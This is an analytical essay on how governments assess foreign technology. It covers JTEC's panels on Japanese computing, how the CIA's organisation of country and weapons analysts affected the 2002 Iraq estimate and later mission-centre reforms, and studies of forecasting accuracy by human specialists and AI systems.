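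For each study JTEC appointed a chair with broad knowledge of the subject and a panel drawn from universities and companies such as IBM and AT&T. Members visited Japanese laboratories, compared the work with American programmes and wrote their own signed chapters. The chair drew up a chart showing Japan's position in each area and whether that position was improving or worsening. JTEC told panellists to stay within their expertise and leave aside wider political and economic questions. Once the draft was written, JTEC sent it to the Japanese hosts. If an author and a host could not agree, the author's statement stayed, with the host's objection in a footnote.

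The panels took little of experts' time. According to Gamota, each panellist probably gave four to six weeks, and JTEC completed more than 22 studies in eight years. If every panel had seven members, 22 studies would have taken 616 to 924 weeks of experts' time, about as much as two analysts working full time for those eight years. Two analysts could not have covered the same range of subjects, which ran from biotechnology to nuclear power. But each study used a different group, so nobody built up eight years of experience.

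### Japanese computing and the Fifth Generation

The Fifth Generation project, which Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran from 1982 to 1992, was the Japanese programme that most worried American AI researchers. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. ICOT, the institute set up to do the work, explains in *Aim of the Project* that the plan was to combine logic programming with parallel processing, in which many processors work at once. In logic programming, the programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. Given the rule that every employee has a pass and the fact that Sato is an employee, it can infer that Sato has a pass.

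Feigenbaum was among those who raised the alarm, arguing in a 1983 book that the United States needed an organised national effort to compete. The Japanese announcement had strongly emphasised AI, but ICOT's researchers concentrated on designing computers that could run logic programs quickly.

JTEC examined computing in 1984, 1987 and 1990. According to Gamota, the 1987 study dealt almost entirely with the Fifth Generation, and the 1990 study reviewed its successes and failures. Gamota acknowledged that many people considered the project a disappointment and that it had missed some of its goals, but he thought it had taught the Japanese things they would need for the next phase of advanced computing.

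The panel for the 1990 study spent a week in Japan in November 1989. JTEC reported that Japan matched or led the United States in electronic components, data storage and supercomputers, while the United States was clearly ahead in computer architecture, software and human interfaces. The panel thought Japan was catching up in architecture and software. It concluded that Japan would come to dominate computing hardware unless the United States took new initiatives.

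Japan went on to build some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but it did not come to dominate computing hardware. The panel had predicted dominance only if the United States failed to act, so this outcome does not strictly refute its forecast. But dominance depends on investment, markets and new competitors as well as engineering, and JTEC had told its panellists to leave out economics. They were much better placed to compare machines in 1989 than to predict who would be selling them ten years later.

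In March 1992, almost 32 years after his Soviet trip, Feigenbaum went to Japan as chair of another panel. *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1994) describes the panel's visits to 19 sites to study programs that apply specialist knowledge, including expert systems, which follow rules taken from human specialists. According to the Stanford University News Service, Feigenbaum told a scientific meeting in 1994 that Japanese companies had mastered the technology and adopted it without endless discussion. One of them, Sekisui, estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. Although this was the company's own figure, it was evidence of practical use, which the Fifth Generation's prototypes could not provide.

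Experts in a technology are good judges of who is using it well, but they are less likely to ask whether it will remain important. AI has since moved away from rules taken from specialists, and most systems today learn from data. The fear that the United States would be overtaken in AI also proved exaggerated. The *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a later American study, found the country ahead in nearly every aspect of the technology.

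Whether Japan's Fifth Generation project failed depends partly on what Japan wanted from it. Shapiro (1992), who had written about the project ten years before, recalled that its ultimate goal had been to build integrated systems for the major computer applications of the following decade. By that standard it failed, because those applications did not end up running on its machines. But Shapiro also recalled that Japan wanted to raise its prestige and answer the charge that it only exploited foreign knowledge, and original research might be enough for that. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* judged it favourably for its contribution to Japanese industry and to the way Europe organised research. Treleaven thought the most valuable part was making the plan, which brought Japan's leading experts together and gave industry a shared view of the future. An American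 panel could inspect the prototype, but it would need to understand Japanese politics to judge which of these aims mattered most to the ministry.

### Language, hosts and memory

Few scientists on these panels could read the language of the country whose research they were judging. *Soviet Science*, an American intelligence paper from the 1950s, noted that very few American graduate schools accepted Russian as one of the two foreign languages science students needed. Soviet journals had meanwhile stopped printing abstracts in English and French. To address the language problem, JTEC put at least one Japanese speaker on each technical team. Gamota considered language no real obstacle and thought that more information on Japanese technology existed in English than Americans could use. That may well have been true of technical results, but a ministry's English publications are a poorer guide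 to its internal arguments because the ministry chooses what to translate.

Hosts also influenced the findings. They rarely refused JTEC teams, and the hardest visits to arrange were to American companies' subsidiaries in Japan. But several times a host wrote afterwards to ask a panel to leave certain technology out of its report. Hosts could also review drafts, which Gamota argued made the assessments more accurate rather than compromising them. Their reviews probably did catch factual errors, but a laboratory has less reason to correct a panel that overrates its work than one that underrates it.

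Early panels could also limit what later ones saw. The first JTEC teams were so disappointed by Japanese universities that for a long time few later teams wanted to visit them except on social calls. Meanwhile, university research was improving, as later teams noticed. Someone who followed Japanese science every year might have spotted the change sooner.

JTEC had no reliable way to follow a subject once a panel had reported. It could repeat a study only if a sponsor paid, and Gamota regretted that no systematic process led from a report to a closer investigation. Computing was an exception, because repeated studies let JTEC compare earlier predictions with results. A few long-serving staff remembered the previous rounds, and some panellists kept up their contacts. One industrial research manager who had been to Japan only once before joining a panel went at least twice a year afterwards.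 Feigenbaum had relied on this kind of continuity in 1960. Staff at RAND followed Soviet computing from year to year, and Willis Ware and Paul Armer of RAND helped him plan his trip and evaluate what he brought back. Without such support, experts may forget even their own findings. When Shapiro reread his ten-year-old report on the Fifth Generation in 1992, he remembered nothing of what he had written.

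## How the CIA divides analysts between countries and themes

Permanent analysts can remember what they found last time, which most visiting panels could not. But their managers have to decide whether someone who studies Chinese missiles should sit with the China specialists or the missile specialists. The CIA has changed how it divides analysts several times. Before the 2003 Iraq war, its weapons specialists and Iraq specialists wrote largely separate papers, which is a well-documented example of what can go wrong.

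### The October 2002 estimate

On 9 September 2002 Senator Richard Durbin asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. These estimates are the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgements and normally take several months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, possessed biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. They also thought it was developing small unmanned aircraft, probably to spread biological agents. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report to the president, all these judgements were wrong.

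Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that Saddam Hussein had ordered his chemical and biological stocks destroyed in 1991. UN sanctions were ruining the economy and threatening his rule, and the UN would lift them only if Iraq disarmed. But he also wanted Iran, Israel and his own people to think he was still dangerous, and a thorough inspection would have exposed his weakness, so he kept obstructing the inspectors. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew the weapons were gone. His generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002, and many commanders apparently went on believing in a hidden reserve.

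The CIA's weapons analysts worked in a centre called WINPAC (Weapons Intelligence, Nonproliferation, and Arms Control), and its Iraq specialists worked in a regional office for the Near East and South Asia. The WMD Commission found that the weapons analysts had not considered how Iraqi politics might affect Saddam's decisions about weapons. One analyst said relations between units like WINPAC and the regional offices varied greatly.

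Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), four former senior intelligence officers who reviewed the agencies' work under contract, described a sharper separation in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*. They found that hardly anyone had tried to explain how Iraq's politics and its weapons programmes affected each other. The same narrowness influenced what the agencies tried to find out. At about the time of the estimate, WINPAC issued a detailed list of what it still needed to know about Iraq's weapons. Its analysts treated the gaps as missing details of active programmes, not as a reason to doubt that the programmes existed. The agencies also collected surprisingly little information about how sanctions had affected Iraqi society, which might have suggested a motive for disarming.

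### What the Iraq specialists would have added

Kerr and colleagues thought highly of the regional analysts, who had accurately forecast, with little hard information, how Iraq's ethnic and tribal factions would react to the war. They found the analysts' papers on Iraq after Saddam especially perceptive. Policymakers apparently paid little attention to this work, while accepting the technical analysis that turned out to be wrong. Kerr's group was not entirely disinterested, since one member, Thomas Wolfe, had once directed the Near East office, and it gave a general verdict without scoring individual forecasts.

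The Iraq specialists were no better than anyone else at assessing the weapons themselves. The WMD Commission found that they, too, assumed Saddam would never disarm. Yet the agencies had the two facts that explained his behaviour. A 1993 estimate called sanctions "Saddam's Achilles' heel", and other papers said that he wanted to intimidate his neighbours. But the estimate also listed as a starting assumption that he would not fully comply with the UN. In twelve years, no agency wrote a paper on whether he might have destroyed the weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region said the idea was so far from how analysts understood Iraq that it would have been very difficult to publish even as an exercise.

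The regional office also made a technical mistake. An Iraqi buying agent had ordered autopilots for small aircraft, along with mapping software that covered the 50 American states. In August 2002 the Near East office reported that the software would provide precise targeting in the United States. The agent said he had ordered it without properly understanding the package. A CIA analyst at first thought he was lying, then found that an earlier version of the supplier's website had offered the software just as he described.

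The commission rejected mirror-imaging as an explanation for the wider failure because other Arabs, including Saddam's own generals, had also believed the weapons existed.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had advised the CIA since the 1970s, reviewed the official inquiries in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) and developed his argument in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). In the book, he accepts that the analysts made serious errors but argues that better analysis would have made their judgements less certain, not fundamentally different. He thinks that at several points their mistaken conclusions made more sense of the available information than the truth did. His argument is about analysis in general, but it also applies to country knowledge.

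A calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking there is a 70% chance that Iraq is armed, and a 90% chance that an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors. Let q be the chance that a disarmed Iraq would obstruct them as well. Once Iraq does obstruct them, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

P(armed | obstruction) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × q)

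An analyst who sees no reason for a disarmed leader to behave like this might set q at 10%, and would become about 95% sure that Iraq was armed. One who understood Saddam's fear of looking weak to Iran might set q at 60%, and would still think Iraq was probably armed, but would be only 78% sure.

Jervis's conclusion depends on taking the information as given, but the analysts' assumptions had also affected the information. Several human sources told the CIA before the war that Iraq had no such weapons. According to the WMD Commission, CIA officers assumed these sources were repeating the official Iraqi line and did not think their reports worth circulating. One source explained that Iraq would never admit to having no weapons because such an admission would be tantamount to suicide in the Middle East. If a respected Iraq specialist had already proposed that motive, someone might have followed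 up the report. Even then, proof would have been hard to obtain because so few Iraqis knew the truth.

Avoiding other errors required an engineer's knowledge. The CIA concluded that Iraq had ordered aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, although the tubes had the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared in 1996. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was expected to have expertise in rockets, had advised that the tubes Iraq wanted were more precise than a rocket needed. Its analysts, who were used to working almost entirely on Soviet weapons, later admitted that they had not known how precise the Iraqi rocket's tubes had to be.

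Some of the best dissents came from technical specialists. The Energy Department said the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and Air Force intelligence said the unmanned aircraft were mainly for reconnaissance. Investigators later supported both judgements. But the Energy Department wrongly agreed, on other evidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

### Mission centres in 2015 and 2021

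In 2015 John Brennan, then director of the CIA, reorganised the agency around mission centres, each of which brought together the analysts, spies and technical staff working on one region or theme. Rodney Faraon, a former CIA China analyst, explained the reasoning in a CNN report relayed by The Statesman. He said closer work between collectors and analysts would improve the agency's choice of sources and its reports. Brennan also wanted directors to be able to add or remove centres as priorities changed. His successor, Mike Pompeo, added one for Iran and one for Korea.

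Centres were not new, since the weapons analysts on Iraq had already worked in one. Kerr and colleagues had complained that single-issue centres took experts from the regional offices and seldom returned them. Brennan partly addressed this by making the regions into centres as well. But this could not increase the supply of people who understood both a country and a technology, and more centres now competed for them.

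In October 2021 the director, William Burns, created a China Mission Center and a Transnational and Technology Mission Center, which would cover new technologies, economic security, climate change and global health (CIA, 2021). He also added a chief technology officer and a scheme to bring in outside technology experts for one or two years. These fellows could keep the agency up to date, but they would leave long before they could become country specialists.

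The CIA closed its separate centres for Iran and Korea and moved their work back to the regional centres for the Near East and for East Asia and the Pacific. A senior CIA official quoted by The Statesman said the change reflected the regional nature of those issues, whereas "China is really global". CBS News' *CIA creates new mission centers focused on China and technology* reported that China was, by design, the only country with its own centre. Michael Morell, a former deputy director, approved of both new centres but thought technology had more room to grow because the agency had "a long way to go" there.

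Other former officials were less impressed. Nick Eftimiades, who had worked at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), said in Breaking Defense's *CIA's New China Mission Center* that American intelligence on China was good at best. He wanted more knowledge of the country and its language, and more engineering skill, and pointed out that comparable knowledge of the Soviet Union had taken decades to build. He hoped the centre would turn to universities. Another former officer complained that Brennan's structure had weakened the CIA at its basic job of stealing secrets, and that the new centre would add staff and office space in Washington when the agency needed people overseas.

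By December 2024 the CIA had 11 centres, listed in its official question-and-answer column, *Ask Molly* (2024). Seven covered places, including China, and four covered themes: technology and other transnational issues, weapons, terrorism and counterintelligence.

### Who would answer a question about China's military AI

At least three of these centres could handle the question "How capable is China's military AI?" The table is an inference from the centres' names and stated purposes.

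| Part of the question | Likely lead | Others with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems the Chinese armed forces have adopted, and who may order their use | China | Weapons and Counterproliferation |
| How good the models and chips are | Transnational and Technology | China |
| Whether AI makes a particular missile or drone more dangerous | Weapons and Counterproliferation | Transnational and Technology; China |
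| Which other armies have bought the systems | The buyer's regional centre | China |

The China centre would probably be responsible for the overall answer, since Burns created it to unify the agency's work on China. But the senior official quoted by The Statesman acknowledged that the China and technology centres "naturally overlap", because technology is the main area of competition between the United States and China.

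Suppose a Chinese army unit invites bids for software that picks out targets in drone video. A technology analyst can judge whether such software would work on the drone's small processor, and a China analyst can say whether the unit buys equipment for the whole army or only runs trials. If they write separate papers, one may report that China has capable targeting software and the other that a minor unit is running an experiment. A reader who sees only the first will overestimate the threat. The two analysts need to write one paper together, and one of them has to be responsible for its conclusion.

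The question also matters at the DIA, which works for the Defense Department and has its own China Mission Group. After Iraq, the WMD Commission recommended more competition between agencies, even though having two of them answer the same question may look wasteful. The problem in that case was that most analysts held the same view, not that they were unaware of each other's views.

The centres also have limited control over their staff. The CIA's five directorates hire and train officers, manage their careers and assign them to mission centres. The CIA compares the directorates to the branches of the armed forces, and the centres to the military commands that use their troops. The head of the China centre may want to keep an analyst on Chinese computing for ten years, but cannot guarantee it if the analyst's directorate expects them to move into management after four years. Creating the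 centre did make it easier for analysts to change subjects while still working on China.

One argument against letting the centres control careers is that an analyst who disputes a centre's main judgement is safer if its managers do not also decide promotions. After the invasion of Iraq, a WINPAC analyst concluded that the agencies' main source on Iraqi biological weapons, an informant code-named Curveball, had made up his story. According to the WMD Commission, the analyst's office director accused him of "making waves", and the analysts who had called for corrections had to leave the centre. But dissent is not necessarily easier in the wider directorate. In staff surveys, 17% of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% in the CIA's analytical directorate as a whole.

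### Long service on one country

According to the WMD Commission, analysts neglected Iraqi politics partly because they rarely stayed on one account long enough to build up the knowledge to judge how a country's circumstances might affect its weapons. Managers also rewarded them for the number of papers they produced, which favoured news over research. One chemical weapons analyst was so busy answering policymakers' questions that he stopped reading the incoming reports and left a junior colleague with no expertise in Iraqi weapons to choose which ones he should see.

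The commission named one exception to the short postings, the State Department's intelligence bureau. The bureau dissented from the 2002 estimate, saying it saw "no compelling evidence" of a comprehensive Iraqi effort to acquire nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that long service improves analysis, but it comes from one bureau on one occasion, and technical specialists at the Energy Department and the Air Force also made sound dissents that were not attributed to long service.

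Long service did not lead analysts to the right answer about Saddam's motives either. The bureau's former head told the commission that analysts had considered whether he was bluffing, out of pride or to deter his enemies. They rejected the idea because they thought a leader who had really disarmed would have no reason to hide it.

A common objection to keeping analysts on one country is that they come to sympathise with it and make excuses for its government, which diplomats call "clientitis". This is plausible, particularly for someone who has friends there and needs visas to go back, but Iraq is a poor example because the analysts who covered it were far too suspicious of its government.

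Iran before the 1979 revolution may not be a better example. Jervis, who wrote a study of the CIA's failure there for the agency in 1979, rejected the common explanation that it misjudged the shah's position because it got most of its information from his secret police. Analysts who focus on a threat can also lose their objectivity, as John Ford's branch seems to have done with Soviet cybernetics.

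Attachment to old views is better documented. In November 1990 the American agencies thought that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a much larger programme than anyone had suspected. The WMD Commission found that this discovery strongly influenced their later work, because analysts had learned that Iraq could hide almost anything. They then took the lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. An analyst who arrived in 2000 might have been less influenced by this memory, but by then the agencies had written the assumption into so many papers that newcomers would have picked it up anyway. The commission warned that working on one account for a long time can worsen an analyst's reliance on past judgements.

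Promotion is the practical difficulty, because if higher pay and rank come only with management, the best analysts have to give up analysis to get them. The CIA therefore created a Senior Analytical Service, which lets people win promotion while remaining analysts. In 2005 the commission reasonably predicted that this "should help build expertise", but it did not show that it had. To show that, the CIA would need to report how long members stayed on their accounts, and whether their judgements were better than those of colleagues who moved.

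Pairing a country specialist with a technical one would address the separation that Kerr and colleagues described. It takes two analysts' time for each paper, and it helps only if they bring different assumptions. A WINPAC analyst and an Iraq specialist paired in 2002 would probably have confirmed each other's beliefs. They would have needed a specific task, such as listing what each would expect to see if Saddam had disarmed and wanted to hide it. The list would have included both obstructed inspections and empty warehouses.

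Pairing can even spread an error from one group of analysts to another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had few chemical weapons left. Then false reports from the source known as Curveball persuaded the biological weapons analysts that Iraq had an active programme, and the chemical analysts reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

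For this reason the commission also wanted groups with a formal duty to argue against the accepted view, "licensed to be troublesome". It warned against letting them argue only that a threat is worse than it looks. In the 1970s an outside panel called Team B had argued that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat. The commission thought there should also have been a Team C to argue that the Soviet Union was weaker than either the CIA or Team B believed. For Chinese AI, one group would argue that China is hiding its best systems and another that its armed forces cannot use the ones they have. The commission did not think such groups were enough, because analysts also have to test alternatives in their daily work.

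### Plans for a smaller, more technical CIA

On 30 June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, announced another reorganisation, centred on technology. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reported that the Directorate of Digital Innovation had become the Directorate of Mission Systems, which would concentrate on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. The directorate gave up open-source intelligence, and its offensive cyber work passed to the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which became a mission centre.

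Ratcliffe said the CIA's future successes would increasingly depend on technology. As an example of what technology could do, he cited the rescue of an American pilot shot down in Iran, which is good evidence that the agency can find one person in a large area. He also cited nearly 400 technology purchases in a few months, which shows how quickly the CIA buys technology. Neither shows how well it can judge what a foreign government intends to do with AI, a different task in which success is much harder to demonstrate.

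In a speech on 8 September, the deputy director, Michael Ellis, said he hoped that in five years the CIA would have "an elite workforce" that was also "minimal" and had a more technical background than today's, according to MeriTalk. He said that competition with China required different expertise and different targets, because much of the relevant information was now in the private sector. A technical degree would help applicants, but the CIA would not require one. Ellis also said that the agency was meeting all its hiring goals for the year and taking on its largest class of operations officers in 20 years. Those officers mainly recruit and run spies, so the size of the class is weak evidence about the supply of China analysts.

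Ellis was right that assessing private companies takes different skills from counting missiles. But many of those skills depend on knowing the country. An analyst of a Chinese AI company, for example, has to understand its accounts, its investors and its obligations to the state. A technical recruit could learn this in time, just as a China specialist could learn how companies train models.

If the agency shrinks, the number of experienced staff it keeps will depend on whether it cuts recruitment or loses people faster. Take the earlier example of an office of 100 people, about 43 of whom have at least eight years' experience. If it recruited eight people a year instead of ten, it would eventually shrink to 80, about 34 of them experienced. If it kept recruiting ten but let attrition rise from 10% to 12.5%, it would also shrink to 80, but only about 27 would be experienced.

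The CIA also hopes that software will save analysts' time. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) describes Ellis's April plan for AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft and edit, sort incoming material and point out trends. Ellis said they would not do the thinking. This could help someone like the chemical weapons analyst who no longer had time to read his reports. But the software would choose what the analyst saw, as the junior colleague had done, and it might well rank a report low because it contradicted what the agency already believed. The CIA could test this by running the software on old files, including those from Iraq, and checking whether it ranked reports from sources who denied that there were any weapons highly.

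Other agencies are adopting similar structures. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, planned to start reorganising into mission centres in October 2026, including one for AI, and to have them fully working in January 2027.

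## Tests of whether specialists forecast better

Keeping country specialists is worth the expense only if they judge a country better than other well-informed people would. Psychologists have tested part of this by asking people for probabilities and scoring the answers against the outcomes. On short-term questions with clear answers, specialists have sometimes done very well, but nobody has shown that they do better than trained outsiders.

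### Tetlock's study of expert judgement

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known study in the 1980s and continued it for almost 20 years. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, among them journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. His questions in 1988 covered up to five years ahead and included whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev (Mellers and colleagues, 2015, *The psychology of intelligence analysis*).

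According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election. Tetlock then scored them on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that will not. Someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance every time would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination.

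*Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the study's size at about 29,000 predictions, while a blog post, *the dismal performance* (2010), gives 82,361. The larger figure probably includes the three outcomes of each question as separate predictions.

According to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book, the experts forecast better than undergraduates but only about as well as "dilettantes", who were professionals answering questions outside their own field. The experts were also more likely than dilettantes to overestimate the chance of rare events and of change in general. People who forecast well in their own field tended to forecast well outside it too, which suggests that forecasting skill is partly separate from knowledge of the subject.

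The dilettantes still knew a fair amount. A Russia specialist asked about Canada, for example, knew how elections usually go and could follow the news. The study therefore suggests that moderate knowledge helps a forecaster but further years of study add little, which weakens the case for an office that hopes to keep people for eight years.

In Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that Tetlock's test was unfairly hard for experts because it left out the easy questions. Any China specialist could say with near certainty that a province's party secretary will still outrank its governor next year, but a newcomer might well get this wrong. A study without such questions misses some of what specialists know, although a government rarely needs a forecast of something that every specialist takes for granted.

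*Long range subjective probability*, a later paper by Tetlock and colleagues on forecasts up to 25 years ahead, found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. A nuclear programme is more like a national AI programme than an election is, because both programmes depend on technical capability and on what a few leaders want.

### How the Brier score works

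Most later studies use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If f is the probability, o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, and there are N forecasts, the score is:

B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that a Chinese province will open a planned computing centre by the end of the year. The forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the centre opens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

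Analysts get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. An analyst who believes the 80% can expect an average of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding up to 100% to sound decisive would give a worse expected score of 0.20. Some tournaments use an older version of the score that also counts the error on the "no" side. This doubles every figure, so it is risky to compare scores from different publications.

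### The American tournaments

A National Academy of Sciences report in 2011 urged American intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their forecasts. The agencies' research funder, IARPA (the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity), then ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams answered hundreds of questions, most about events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability estimate lay between 10% and 90%.

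Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. In *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported that training people in probability, having them work in teams, and grouping the best performers together improved both calibration and discrimination. The best performers became known as superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes research by Mellers which found that superforecasters could discriminate between events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days.

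The evidence that these volunteers beat professional analysts is weaker. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) cites a *Washington Post* column reporting that the tournament's best methods produced more accurate forecasts than the intelligence agencies. The paper gives no figures, and Tetlock and Mellers were writing about their own victory. Even if the report was right, it compared the pooled forecasts of people selected from thousands for their accuracy with the ordinary output of analysts who had not been selected or trained that way. An agency could train, group and score its country specialists in the same way, and they might improve as much as the volunteers did.

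Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, more directly compared forecasts from analysts' written reports with those from an internal prediction market. Staff from across an intelligence community bet on the same kinds of events, and the market price served as a probability. The market was more accurate. But its traders also worked in intelligence, and some may have been specialists on the countries concerned, so the result supports pooling many opinions over relying on one report but provides little evidence about generalists. Analysts also usually express their forecasts in words, so anyone who scores a report has to decide what number "likely" stands for.

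### Canadian intelligence forecasts

A Canadian government unit avoided that problem by having its analysts write down numbers. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 of these analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa. They normally had postgraduate degrees, and many had worked or travelled extensively in their regions. In internal drafts, they gave each forecast a number from 0 to 10, which the finished reports omitted. One forecast, for example, put the chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months at 1 in 10. Two experts from outside the unit then established what had happened.

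The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their mean Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down as follows:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first figure, 0.240, is the score someone would get by using the overall frequency as the probability of every event. The analysts improved on this by 0.182 through discrimination and lost 0.016 through imperfect calibration. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182 divided by 0.240), compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study.

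They were also too cautious. Mandel and Barnes calculated that moving most forecasts further from 50%, for instance from 75% to 90%, would have cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The unit could learn this only by tracking the accuracy of its forecasts. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) notes that most intelligence organisations do not do this.

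Experience seemed to help a little. If one event that happened and one that did not were picked at random, senior analysts would have given the higher probability to the one that happened about 95% of the time, and junior analysts about 91%. "Senior" generally meant more than four years in the unit, although Barnes also counted earlier experience in a similar unit or in the region.

This is the most direct evidence that long service improves judgement, but it is not strong. The test treated the forecasts as independent, but there were only seven senior analysts, so one or two exceptional people could account for much of the difference. Weaker analysts may also have left before they became senior. Experience had no significant effect when Mandel and Barnes modelled it together with the difficulty, importance and time frame of each forecast.

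Tetlock and Mellers welcomed the study but doubted that it contradicted Tetlock's own. Almost all the Canadian forecasts (96%) covered less than a year, whereas Tetlock's experts had done worst on questions about events five or more years away. The Canadians had to defend their forecasts to managers, while Tetlock's experts were anonymous. The Canadians' questions may also have been easier, which Tetlock and Mellers compared to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it hardly changes, rather than in St Louis. More than half the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts were nearly certain and were right.

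The best teams in the American tournament had Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts' over similar periods. But the teams answered different questions, and no generalists answered the Canadian ones, so the study cannot show whether the analysts' regional knowledge gave them an advantage.

### AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human generalists on short-term questions. The main benchmark is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI explains. In 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 several systems were statistically level with superforecasters,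 according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

ForecastBench now also reports an index on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. In July the superforecasters scored 69.3 and the fourth-ranked entrant, Foresight-v3, scored 67.7, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range* by Lightning Rod, which developed Foresight-v3.

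The superforecasters' figure is the least reliable part of this comparison, because the institute last collected their predictions in 2024 and adjusts statistically for the different questions that models have answered since. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and has an obvious interest in the result, disputes it in *Not So Fast*. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the entrants see the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants scored worse than the price they were given and that none demonstrably beat it. Part of the AI systems' accuracy on these questions therefore comes from other forecasters' work.

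Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cleaner test in which professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* describe the method. Ten professionals had three days for each question, and the AI systems had to answer in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the score is:

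100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the AI systems and the professionals tied. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best AI systems averaged −20.03, roughly equivalent to giving the actual outcome 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. In the latest results, for summer 2026, the ten best averaged −0.26, effectively a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, also reports that professionals still took the top four individual places. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition.

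Price and speed may matter more to an agency than a small gain in accuracy. Hindustan Times reports that a superforecasters' forecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. AI systems can sometimes read foreign-language sources, too. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes Preseen's system reading election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board.

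None of these tests compared AI with specialists forecasting events in their own country. Many of the questions were not about foreign governments, and typical examples were about Tesla's deliveries and American petrol prices.

### What the scores leave out

The organisers write the questions in every tournament, and deciding what to ask is often the hardest part of intelligence work. A tournament might ask whether the imaginary ministry that promised twenty computing centres with 100,000 chips will announce by 31 December that all twenty are open. A good generalist could correctly put this at 90%, because ministries like to announce success, but the government reading the forecast would still not know that most of the chips had never arrived. A specialist would ask how many servers had been delivered and were in use.

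Much of what analysts write cannot be scored as a forecast. Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgements and could use only 39% of them. A quarter of the total explained why something had happened, and another 15% were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"). Among the forecasts with numbers, about a fifth had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too loose or the evidence was mixed. Interpreting an ambiguous party document is closer to this unscored work than to answering a tournament question.

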